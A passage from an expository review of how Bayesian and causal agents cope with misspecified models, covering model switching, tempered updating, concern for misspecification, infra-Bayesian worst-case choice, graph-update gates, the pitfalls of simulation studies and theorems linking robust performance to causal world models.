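plus a one-off cost that grows with the number of variables. As in Varıcı and colleagues' bound, d is the largest number of direct causes and L the length of the longest path, while κ is a constant above 1. If the agent knows the graph, κ drops out. With κ = 1.5 and L = 3, for example, not knowing the graph would make the main term about 2.8 times as large.

This agent must still be given the number of variables, a limit on d and a minimum effect size. The noise terms must be independent, which rules out hidden common causes, and every intervention must shift the average of every downstream variable by more than that minimum. If X raises Y along one path and lowers it equally along another, the average of Y won't change, and the algorithm will wrongly classify X as not upstream of Y.

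A universal prior goes much further, giving some probability to every computable environment and more to those that a short program can describe. AIXI, the theoretical agent discussed at the start, uses such a prior. Program length depends on the programming language, but this matters little for prediction. Translating between languages adds a fixed number of bits, so a badly chosen language lowers the agent's log-likelihood by a fixed amount.

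*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, shows that an agent with a universal prior can act in ways that keep it from discovering that its model is wrong. For a given policy, they construct a universal prior that puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns a little reward, the agent never departs from it and so never learns that this belief is false.

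For example, suppose a policy earns 0.6 per round, and departing from it would earn 1 per round. The agent gives probability 1/2 to this true environment and 1/2 to one in which departing means earning nothing from then on. It values departure at 0.5 per round, so it stays with the policy and loses 0.4 per round for as long as it runs. This happens even though the problem is realizable, meaning the agent's prior includes the true environment.

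Being universal doesn't make a prior safe, because the agent's good behaviour still depends on the designer's choice of language, even if nobody would choose one this perverse. Making the agent explore would let it discover that a threat is empty, but would be ruinous if the threat were real.

### Switching to a better model

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, analyses an agent that uses one model and switches to a rival when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold. The Bayes factor is the probability that the rival gave to all the data so far, divided by the probability that the current model gave. Ba chose this rule over averaging the models because people can't plausibly assign probabilities to every theory they might one day consider.

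Switching would help the dieter who believes that a blood chemical causes good health. At a supplement cost of 0.4, her records favour the true graph by about 0.2 bits per period. If she compared her model with the true graph and switched at a threshold of 1,000 (about 10 bits), she would switch after roughly 50 periods. The tribe with its dawn ritual would never switch, because its false model and the true one make the same predictions for every morning it has seen.

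Ba asks which models can survive when the rival could be anything, including the truth. A model survives if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually settles on it for good. To be able to survive every rival, a model must meet two conditions:

1. It can lead the agent into a stable pattern of actions whose results it predicts exactly.
2. Its prior gives the parameter values behind those predictions a total probability greater than 1 divided by the threshold.

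The second condition concerns how long the agent takes to learn a model's best parameters. Suppose the agent switches models when the Bayes factor exceeds 20, and its current model has 100 equally likely parameter values, of which only one predicts correctly. The Bayes factor for a rival model that starts with the correct value will reach about 100, so the agent will switch. If the current model had only ten values, the factor would settle at about 10, and the agent might never switch.

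A model can meet both conditions without being true, as the tribe's model does. A crude false model with a single parameter value can even be harder to dislodge than a correct model with many values. Ba applies this to people who consume biased media and finds that a simple two-sided view of politics can replace a more detailed, correct view.

Raising the threshold makes the agent less likely to abandon a good model by bad luck, but slower to abandon a model that predicts less accurately than its rival. The agent will still switch eventually, because the evidence for the rival keeps growing and passes any threshold. If the current model is true and has no free parameters, the chance that a false rival ever reaches the threshold is at most 5% for a threshold of 20 and 0.1% for a threshold of 1,000.

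Whether an agent can detect that its model is wrong depends on which alternatives it considers. If they are all small variations on the current model, such as other straight lines for the monopolist with the wrong demand curve, a false model can survive because it fits better than the others. The agent could instead look for any departure from its model's predictions, without a specific alternative in mind. But this kind of check can miss a great deal. The detector in Chang's Trivium responded to only 1 of 40 changes.

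### Giving each observation less weight

An agent that distrusts its models can also learn from them more slowly. It raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before updating:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. The effect on the odds is large. The table uses the fair coin from earlier and two agents that each consider only two false models:

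| η | Odds on 0.6 over 0.3 after 50 heads in 100 | Odds on 0.8 over 0.2 after 55 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 794 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

In the last column both models are equally far from the truth, so any confidence is unjustified, and the smallest η does best.

An agent can choose the learning rate η from the data with Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes method. For each candidate η, the method goes through the observations in order and scores how well a single model drawn from the current posterior predicts the next observation, averaged over draws. It then picks the η with the best total score. Scoring single models avoids the problem in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, where an average of bad models scored well. SafeBayes restored good predictions in that experiment.

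If one of the models is true, an agent with η fixed at 0.5 needs twice as much data to reach the same odds. SafeBayes reduces the extra data needed if it picks an η near 1 when the models are good.

However, even with slower updating, the agent still becomes nearly certain of the model with the lower divergence, for any η above zero and however small the gap between the models. If a bad action looks best under that model, the agent will still end up taking it.

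A lower η also doesn't help an agent recover from false certainty any sooner. When the noise ended, the agent with two slot machines had odds of more than 300,000 to 1 on the wrong one, and it needed about 158 rounds to return to even odds. With η = 0.5, its odds would have been only about 550 to 1, but each new result would also have counted half as much, so it would still have needed about 158 rounds. Discounting old observations more than new ones would speed up recovery, but the agent's beliefs would then never settle, even in a stable environment.

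### Caution that grows with poor fit

Doubts about a model can affect an agent's choices as well as its beliefs. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that updates by Bayes' rule in the ordinary way but chooses more cautiously when its models have explained the data badly. It values an action a at

Σ μ(q) × min over p of [expected utility of a under p + KL(p, q)/λ], summed over models q,

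where μ(q) is the posterior probability of model q, and KL(p, q) is the divergence between p and what q predicts for that action. For each model, the agent imagines an opponent who replaces q with a less favourable distribution p but pays a penalty for straying from q. The number λ measures the agent's concern. When λ is close to 0, the penalty is prohibitive and the agent trusts its models. When λ is large, the opponent can do almost anything, and the agent prepares for the worst.

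The data determine λ. After t rounds,

λ = S / (c × t),

where S is the log-likelihood by which the agent's best model falls short of the best distribution in a much wider, unrestricted class, and c is a constant that sets how tolerant the agent is.

Lanzani gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays 0. The agent considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.9 and 0.4. Since 0.4 is closer to the truth, an ordinary Bayesian settles on it, bets on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average, forever.

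The best model falls short by about 0.081 nats per toss, so λ approaches 0.081/c. The values that the agent then gives to a bet on tails are these:

| c | λ | Value of betting on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

With c below 0.2, the agent stays out and stops losing, but it doesn't discover that it should bet on heads, which would earn 0.2 per round.

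If one of the models is true, S stays small instead of growing with t. It averages about half a nat for each action the agent has tried, so λ shrinks towards zero and the agent comes to behave like an ordinary Bayesian. The agent is unnecessarily cautious at the start, and this period lasts about ten times as long if c is ten times smaller.

Lanzani considers decision problems that meet a continuity condition and in which the same model fits best whatever the agent does. For any such problem, Lanzani proves that some value of c gives the agent a long-run average payoff almost as good as the best it could guarantee against every possible outcome. With the same value of c, the payoff is almost the best possible if one of the agent's models is very nearly true. In another version of the article, Lanzani drops these conditions and proves a weaker result for when a model is very nearly true. The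 agent then loses little more than an ordinary Bayesian with a true model could lose by never trying some actions.

The agent's long-run behaviour depends on how its concern responds to poor fit. If concern grows too slowly compared with S/t, the agent can only settle at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern at all. If concern grows too fast, the agent eventually chooses by the worst case, even when its models are only slightly wrong. Under the rule above, the agent settles on an action that is best given its best-fitting models and the level of concern that action itself produces.

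Sometimes no action is stable in this way. In Lanzani's example of a central bank, an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable, which none of the bank's models allows for. The bank's concern rises and it becomes conservative. Its models fit the results of a conservative policy well, so its concern fades and it becomes aggressive again.

The coin agent would do the same if it saw the coin only when it bet. While it stayed out, it would record no misfit, so λ would fall and the agent would start betting again. With c = 0.1, it would bet in half of all rounds and lose 0.1 per round on average. With c = 0.01, it would bet in one round out of 20 and lose 0.01 per round on average.

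No single value of c works for every decision problem, so someone has to choose it to suit the stakes. A deeper difficulty is that how well a model fits the data doesn't determine how good the agent's decisions are. In Lanzani's version of the income-tax example, a worker can earn 1, taxed at an average rate of 1/4, or 2, taxed at an average rate of 1/2. Earning 2 takes extra effort she values at 0.4, so her net payoff is 0.75 from the lower income and 0.6 from the higher. She thinks the tax rate is the same at both. While she earns 2, the rate of 1/2 she sees fits her model, but it leads her to expect only 0.5 from the lower income, so she keeps working too much.

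Her model also overstates the variance of her tax, which it puts at 2 instead of the true 1. This error worsens the model's fit by about 0.1 nats per period. With c = 0.1, her λ is about 1, and she moves to the lower income because it exposes her less to a tax she doesn't understand. The error about variance is harmless in itself, but it makes her cautious. If she had been right about the variance, her model would have fitted perfectly at the income she earned, her concern would have faded, and she would have kept working too much.

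Caution can also make an agent's mistake worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who doesn't realise that higher prices attract better goods, and so bids too low. Because the buyer's model fits badly, the buyer becomes more cautious and bids even less, since the safest bid is zero.

### Choosing by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, builds caution into the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to every observation, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, such as all those in which a coin's chance of heads stays between 0.4 and 0.6 on every toss. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It calculates each action's lowest expected reward under any member and takes the action for which this is highest.

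The truth then only has to lie somewhere in the set. The chance of heads could follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to store, and the agent's guarantee would still hold as long as the chance stayed within the range. Agents can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty by putting an ordinary prior over several such sets.

Learning is harder, because an agent that simply updates every member of the set may abandon its own plans. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black and yellow in unknown proportions. If a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, and wins 1 if it correctly guesses whether the ball is red or black.

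Before the draw, the agent plans to guess black. That plan wins on both black and yellow, so it wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while a plan to guess red could win with a probability as low as 1/3. The agent then hears "not yellow". If the urn has no black balls, black is certain to lose, so the worst-case probability of winning with black is now 0. For red it is still 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

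Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by adding a number, b, to each member of the set to record what the agent would have won in the cases that the observation ruled out. For the urn without black balls, b is 2/3, the probability of having won with a yellow ball.

| Stage | Worst-case value of red | Worst-case value of black |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow", ordinary updating | 1/3 | 0 |
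| After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian updating | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It stores only the extreme members of each set, since the others can never be the worst case. When they gave it a set with only one member, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

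In one experiment, two arms pay 1 with probabilities that can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always plays arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. They also note that their agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying more, which is right if an adversary sets the probabilities but forgoes reward if they are stable.

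A second experiment uses Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing 1. A predictor puts 10 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 2. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule, not whether it could cope with a wrong model.

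The third experiment has a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. The regret figures imply that this happens on 1% of pulls and that a run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent learns about the arms in the ordinary way but assigns no probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action that looks best:

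| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, which means that its caution led it to play the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. Judging by the medians, more than about 6% of worlds must be risky for the infra-Bayesian agent to do better than the Bayesian that expects 1%.

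The experiment shows the danger of a bad prior, but it does not test misspecification, because every agent's hypotheses include both kinds of world. The bad prior is also extreme. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives more reward, it will avoid that arm if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4%, so an agent that considered both kinds equally likely would also have been cautious. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of not needing a probability for the risky world. However, the possibilities it considers must include the danger, and if they include a disaster for every action, the worst case gives it little reason to prefer any of them.

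The implementation covers only problems with a fixed state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Guarding against bad updates

An agent that revises its graph as it goes can replace a good graph with a bad one. AgentCBO, the optimiser that gets help from a language model, has a gate that decides whether to accept each new graph. Wei and colleagues designed it to accept a graph only if

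- the new graph differs from the current one,
- at least one variable that the optimiser can set affects the outcome, and
- the confidence score is at least 0.5 + D/2, or 0.9 if that is lower.

D is the number of changed arrows among the outcome and the variables that lead to it, divided by the number of pairs in that group. A group of five variables has ten pairs, so a proposal that changes four arrows has a D of 0.4 and needs a score of 0.7.

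The stress test described earlier gave the optimiser a corrupted graph for the prostate cancer benchmark, with two arrows reversed, one deleted and one added. With the gate active, the optimiser rejected the graph and did exactly as well as without the corruption in all ten runs. Bypassing the gate made the results worse by 0.139 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.284. In the main results for this benchmark, knowing the correct graph improved the outcome by 0.21 compared with using no graph, so the loss from the corruption was about two-thirds the size of the gain from a correct graph.

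This was one corruption in one environment, and the optimiser started from a valid graph. If it had started from a bad graph, the same gate could have blocked the correction, since a proposal that repairs many arrows needs as high a score as one that breaks them. Over the ten benchmarks, the gate accepted a new graph in 11% to 33% of the rounds in which the optimiser searched for one. These rates don't show how many good proposals it rejected, because some of the other rounds may have produced the same graph again.

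The confidence score is also a weak check on whether the graph is correct. In the basic version of AgentCBO, half of the score depends on the number of passive observations and half on the share of proposed arrows that the language model considers likely. The score doesn't use the results of interventions. A language model that was consistently wrong could therefore give a false graph a high score, though the method also runs statistical tests on the passive data before it proposes a graph.

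### What the agent still has to assume

Each protection replaces the assumption that one of the agent's models is true with a different one:

| Protection | What still has to hold | An error that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| More models | The larger set contains the truth, and the prior doesn't discourage finding it | A feared penalty that the agent never tests |
| Switching | A better rival is available | A false model that predicts the agent's own results exactly |
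| Slower updating | The best-fitting model leads to good actions | A good fit that recommends a bad action |
| Caution that grows with poor fit | Harmful errors show up as poor fit, and c suits the problem | A harmful error that fits well |
| Worst-case choice | The set contains the truth and isn't too wide | A danger outside the set |
| Guarded updates | The current graph is good, and the confidence score is informative | An error in the graph the agent started with |

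Nearly all of these safeguards fail for the tribe with its ritual. The tribe's false model correctly predicts every sunrise it sees, so no rival model can overtake it, slower updating changes nothing, and there is no misfit to detect. A gate would protect the false model. Choosing by the worst case would make the tribe keep performing the ritual, because the worst case of skipping it is that the sun doesn't rise.

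A larger set of models can help if the tribe also plans ahead. Suppose a sunrise gives the tribe a reward of 10, and performing the ritual reduces that day's reward by 1. Skipping the ritual once risks a net loss of 9, but if the sun rises anyway, the tribe can drop the ritual and gain 1 every day from then on. With 1,000 days to go, the experiment is worthwhile if the tribe gives a probability of at least 1% to the true model, in which the sun rises without the ritual. If a missed ritual would stop the sun forever under the false model, the tribe has to be 90% sure of the true model for the experiment to be worthwhile.

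## What can simulation studies establish, and what can they not?

Most of the evidence about these failures and protections comes from simulations. A simulation can prove that a failure is possible and show what caused it, because the researcher knows the true causal graph. It can't show how often the failure happens outside the simulated environments, or rule out errors that nobody thought to simulate. An agent that passes many simulated tests may still have a wrong causal model, although some theorems show that a causal model can be inferred from good performance over a wide enough range of conditions.

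### What simulations do well

A single simulated example can refute a general claim. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment shows that Bayesian averaging can predict far worse than the best model in its set, but it does not show how often real data cause the same failure.

Simulations can also isolate the cause of a drop in performance. When Wei and colleagues deleted one arrow from the causal graph and reran their optimiser with the same environment and random seeds, only the change to the graph could explain a consistent drop. If an agent chose a poor treatment in a real hospital, the reason might be a missing arrow, an unusual group of patients or a change in the disease, and nobody could treat the same patients again with a corrected graph to find out which.

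Comparisons between agents are reliable only for the conditions the researcher tested. The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a bad prior when 99% of worlds were risky, and much worse when 1% were. Deleting an arrow did significant harm in five of Wei and colleagues' ten environments, but those ten weren't a random sample of the problems people might want to solve.

### How many runs are enough?

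Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using Simulation Studies to Evaluate Statistical Methods*, recommend planning a study under five headings. For a test of a causal agent, the plan might look like this:

| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether deleting one arrow from the agent's graph reduces its reward |
| Data-generating mechanisms | Random graphs of ten variables, with and without hidden common causes |
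| Target | The best intervention in each world |
| Methods | An agent with the correct graph, the same agent with an arrow deleted, and a graph-blind agent |
| Performance measures | Average regret per round, and the difference between agents |

They also recommend reporting the Monte Carlo standard error of each result, which measures the uncertainty due to the limited number of runs. For an average over n independent runs, it is the standard deviation of a single run's result divided by √n.

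The same quantity determines how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose two agents face the same worlds with the same random seeds, and the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one seed to the next. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.05, using a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. The number of seeds required is about

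((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.05)² ≈ 126,

where 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to 0.025 would quadruple the number to about 500.

The main tests of causal Bayesian optimisation used 20 seeds, which would give the researcher in this example only about a one in five chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size that found no significant harm would therefore be weak evidence that the wrong arrow was harmless.

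Running both agents on the same seeds greatly reduces the number of runs needed to compare them. Suppose each agent's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, mostly because some worlds are easier than others. If the two agents' rewards are correlated at 0.92, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, as above. If the agents faced separate sets of worlds, the same test would need nearly 1,600 runs per agent.

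### What no failures can prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 runs.

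The runs have to be independent. If the 300 runs consist of ten worlds with 30 seeds each, and whether the agent fails depends only on the world, the researcher has tested only ten cases. If the agent fails in none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%.

The bound also applies only to the distribution of worlds that the researcher drew from. Suppose one simulated world in 10,000 has a hidden common cause that always makes the agent fail. A test of 300 worlds has a 97% chance of missing it, and a bound of 1% would be correct. But in a clinic that has such a common cause, the agent will fail every time. If the simulator never generates hidden common causes, even a million runs would not show how the agent copes with them.

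### When the simulator shares the agent's assumptions

Researchers who study inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image of the body from scanner readings, call it an "inverse crime" to test a method on data generated with the same simplified equations that the method assumes. The method then looks better than it would on real readings, which don't follow those equations exactly.

Tests of causal agents can have the same problem. Suppose an agent assumes that the recovery rate changes linearly with the dose of a drug. It tries doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and finds recovery rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, so it chooses the maximum dose, 6. If the simulator is also linear, 80% of patients recover and the agent has made the best choice. If recovery actually peaks at a dose of 3 and falls at the same rate beyond it, the agent sees the same data, but only 20% of patients recover at the dose it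 chooses.

Several of the simulations described earlier gave their agents correct assumptions about the environment. Ortega and Braun's bulb agent considered two models, one of which was true, and every agent in Shinohara and colleagues' study started with the true noise variance. Such simulations are still useful for studying a different problem or checking that a program works. An agent that fails even when all its assumptions hold probably has a programming error, or a weakness unrelated to misspecification. But success under those conditions is not evidence that the agent can cope with a wrong model.

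A researcher can reduce the problem by having someone else write the simulator, or by making the simulated world more complicated than any of the agent's models. It also helps to test the agent in two simulators, one that shares its assumption and one that doesn't. In the drug example, the agent's regret is 0 in the first and 0.3 per patient in the second, and the difference shows how much its success depends on that assumption.

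### Clues that give away the graph

Simulated data can also contain accidental clues to the causal graph. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) studied programs that learn causal graphs from passive data. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) They found that in data from commonly used simulators, variables later in the causal order tend to have higher variance.

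For example, suppose that in the chain X → Z → Y, each variable equals its direct cause, if it has one, plus independent noise with variance 1. Then X has variance 1, Z has variance 2 and Y has variance 3, because each variable adds its own noise to the variation of the one before it. A program can find the causal order by sorting the variables by variance, without any causal reasoning.

Reisach and colleagues found that this clue could explain the strong performance of some well-known algorithms, and that a simple baseline that used it did just as well. The clue may be missing from real data, partly because variance depends on the units of measurement. Recording X in units a tenth of the size would raise its variance from 1 to 100 and move it to the end of the order, without changing any causes. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, the algorithms no longer found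 the true graph, or even one that implied the same independences.

Rescaling doesn't remove every clue. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Z and 0.82 between Z and Y, whatever the units. If the arrows were reversed and the simulator followed the same rule, the larger correlation would be between X and Z. A program that used this pattern in the simulated data could therefore still tell the two chains apart, although in general they fit passive data equally well. Reisach and colleagues show that simulators which produce the variance clue also leave a similar pattern in the covariances.

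In Chain-hard, one of the environments in Huang and colleagues' survey, the variables' variances hint at their causal order. If the variables are normally distributed, the environment's equations give X a variance of 1, Z 1.25 and Y 15.5 in passive data. This clue could help an optimiser that has to learn the causal graph, but not one that receives the graph from the researcher. A researcher can check whether a method relies on the clue by randomly changing each variable's units, which should make no difference to a sound method.

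### Tuning and selective reporting

A researcher who adjusts an agent until it does well on the test worlds will overestimate how well it does elsewhere. Suppose a setting has no effect, and the researcher tries 20 values of it with 20 seeds each. If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, each average has a standard error of about 0.045. The best of the 20 averages will typically be about 0.08 above the true value, more than the 0.05 difference that the researcher in the earlier example was looking for. This advantage would disappear on new worlds.

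Tuning can also produce a real improvement that doesn't carry over to other worlds. For example, an agent tuned on worlds that never change will end up with a learning rate close to zero, so it will adapt very slowly when a mechanism changes. Testing on new seeds from the same simulator wouldn't reveal this, so the final test should include kinds of worlds that weren't used for tuning. The researcher should also tune the rival agents as carefully as the favoured one, or the comparison may only measure differences in tuning effort.

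Selective reporting creates false findings in a similar way. If none of 20 wrong arrows has an effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. Reporting only significant results also exaggerates real effects. In the comparison with 20 seeds and a true difference of 0.05, a result has to reach about 0.09 to be significant, and the significant results average about 0.11, more than twice the true difference.

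Researchers can prevent much of this by choosing the environments and the main measure in advance and by reporting every comparison. If they change the measure later, they should disclose it, as Alderete and colleagues did.

### Does good performance require a correct causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent does well in every test, and the tests cover a large enough set of changes to the environment, the agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

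In Richens and Everitt's setting, a true causal graph connects variables that each have finitely many values. The agent may see some of these variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. The environment changes through mixtures of "local interventions". A local intervention applies a fixed rule to a variable regardless of the others, such as setting it to 1 or swapping 0 and 1, and a mixture chooses between such interventions at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the changed environment. They compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment and must make good decisions there without experimenting.

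The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the utility.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables.
- The variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
- Whoever reconstructs the graph knows the list of variables and the utility function.

Under these assumptions, an agent's optimal choices under all mixtures of local interventions reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameter values, for example when a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the agent cares only about its average.

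The proof looks for points where the agent changes its mind. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a 2025 workshop paper, give an abstract example that can be pictured as a door and an alarm. The agent predicts whether the alarm is silent or ringing, and it earns 1 if it is right. When the door is closed, the alarm is silent with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it as follows:

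1. Close the door. The agent predicts silence.
2. Make the alarm ring directly. The agent predicts ringing.
3. Mix the two, closing the door with probability q and otherwise making the alarm ring. The alarm is then silent with probability 0.7q, so the agent switches its prediction when 0.7q = 0.5, at q = 5/7.
4. Find this switching point by trying many values of q, and calculate 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7.

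The observer then opens the door and uses the same method to find that the alarm is silent with probability 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, the door affects the alarm. In a larger graph, the observer starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards, holding other variables fixed.

If the agent is imperfect, the switching point is less informative. An agent whose regret is at most 0.1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78 instead of exactly 0.7. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. This error may make weak arrows impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

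This is consistent with the many cases in which a wrong graph did no harm, because each of those graphs was harmless for one set of decisions in one environment. The dieter who added an arrow from the supplement to health, for example, would make a bad decision only if someone offered her a drug that changed the chemical directly. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that make good decisions under every such change, and nearly every arrow matters under at least one of them.

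So an agent can't become this robust from passive data alone if the data fit several causal graphs equally well, as in the bulb example.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model, so an observer could reconstruct one from them. It doesn't show that the agent stores a causal graph or reasons with one, because a table listing the right decision for every change would also meet the condition. A researcher can read a simple Bayesian agent's posterior over graphs directly, so the theorem is more useful for agents whose beliefs nobody can read this way, such as neural networks.

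### When actions affect the environment

Richens and Everitt's first assumption excludes many problems that causal agents face. In the email campaign, for example, the choice of product affected the subject line, and the subject line affected clicks. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model, even when their actions affect the environment.

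The workshop version replaces that assumption with others. The observer must already know which variables the decision affects directly and how likely each result is. In the email campaign, the observer would need to know how the choice of product affects the pool of emails, which is part of what a causal agent might need to learn. The agent's policies must also be exactly optimal, and the time required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty two-valued variables have about a million combinations of values.

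Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply their method to decisions over time, provided the mechanisms stay the same. They describe a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but not in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. An observer who studied the agent on two rainy days would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect the soil.

### When performance is good only on average

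Richens and Everitt require low regret under every change. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires it only on average over a set of tests, and allows agents that choose partly at random. In one of his settings, the agent sees the full state of the environment and its actions may affect what happens next. In each test, the agent bets on whether an action, tried n times in a given state, will lead to a given next state more than k times. It then has to make the n attempts.

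Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and n = 10. An optimal agent bets on "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most k" when k is 3 or higher. Nayebi's formula subtracts a half from the number of "more than" bets and divides by n, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With n = 100 it gives 0.295, so longer tests estimate the probability more precisely.

For an imperfect agent, one version of the bound on the average error in these estimates is

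1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average regret),

plus a small term that shrinks like 1/n. Regret here is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. With n = 1,000 and an average regret of 2%, the error is at most about 0.085. An average can hide serious failures, however. An agent that failed completely on ten tests out of 1,000 and was perfect on the rest would have an average regret of only 1%.

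The result recovers each action's effect on the whole next state, provided that choosing an action counts as an intervention, but it doesn't in general recover the causal relations between variables within the same state. For example, if a state consists of a door and an alarm, an observer may learn exactly how every action affects the pair without learning whether the door affects the alarm.

If an agent sees only part of its environment, it can perform perfectly on simple bets without revealing the probabilities it assigns. An agent that thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 will make the same even-money bet as one that thinks the probability is 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bet is the same on every test. An observer can estimate the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery,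 and varying the lottery's known chance of winning. For an agent with no regret, the root-mean-square error of these estimates is at most 0.5 with one lottery and 0.05 with ten evenly spaced ones.

### Why a finite set of tests falls short

No simulation study can test every change that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. A variable with two values allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, fixing it at 0 or fixing it at 1. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, which is more than a million, and these can be mixed in infinitely many ways. A study that tested 300 combinations would cover less than 0.03% of them and none of the mixtures.

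A limited test can easily fail to reveal that an agent's graph is missing an arrow. Suppose an alarm is silent with probability 0.7 when the door is closed and 0.6 when it is open. An agent whose graph has no arrow from the door to the alarm believes that the probability is 0.65 in both cases. It still correctly predicts that silence is more likely whether the door is open or closed, and that the alarm will ring when someone makes it ring directly. It also makes the best prediction in equal mixtures of these interventions.

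The agent's mistake affects its predictions only if q is between about 0.71 and 0.77 with the door closed, or between 0.77 and 0.83 with it open. Even then, its regret is at most 0.08. A researcher would find no fault with the agent if they tried only q = 0, q = ½ and q = 1, or if they tried every mixture but accepted a regret of 0.1.

Many simulations also let the agent learn during the test. An agent with no causal graph can find the best action in each changed environment by trial and error if it gets thousands of rounds there. An observer could then reconstruct causal relations from its final choices, but the agent would have obtained that information from the tests. It could not predict the effect of a change it had never practised on. To find out what an agent already knows, a researcher has to describe a new change to it and score its first decision.

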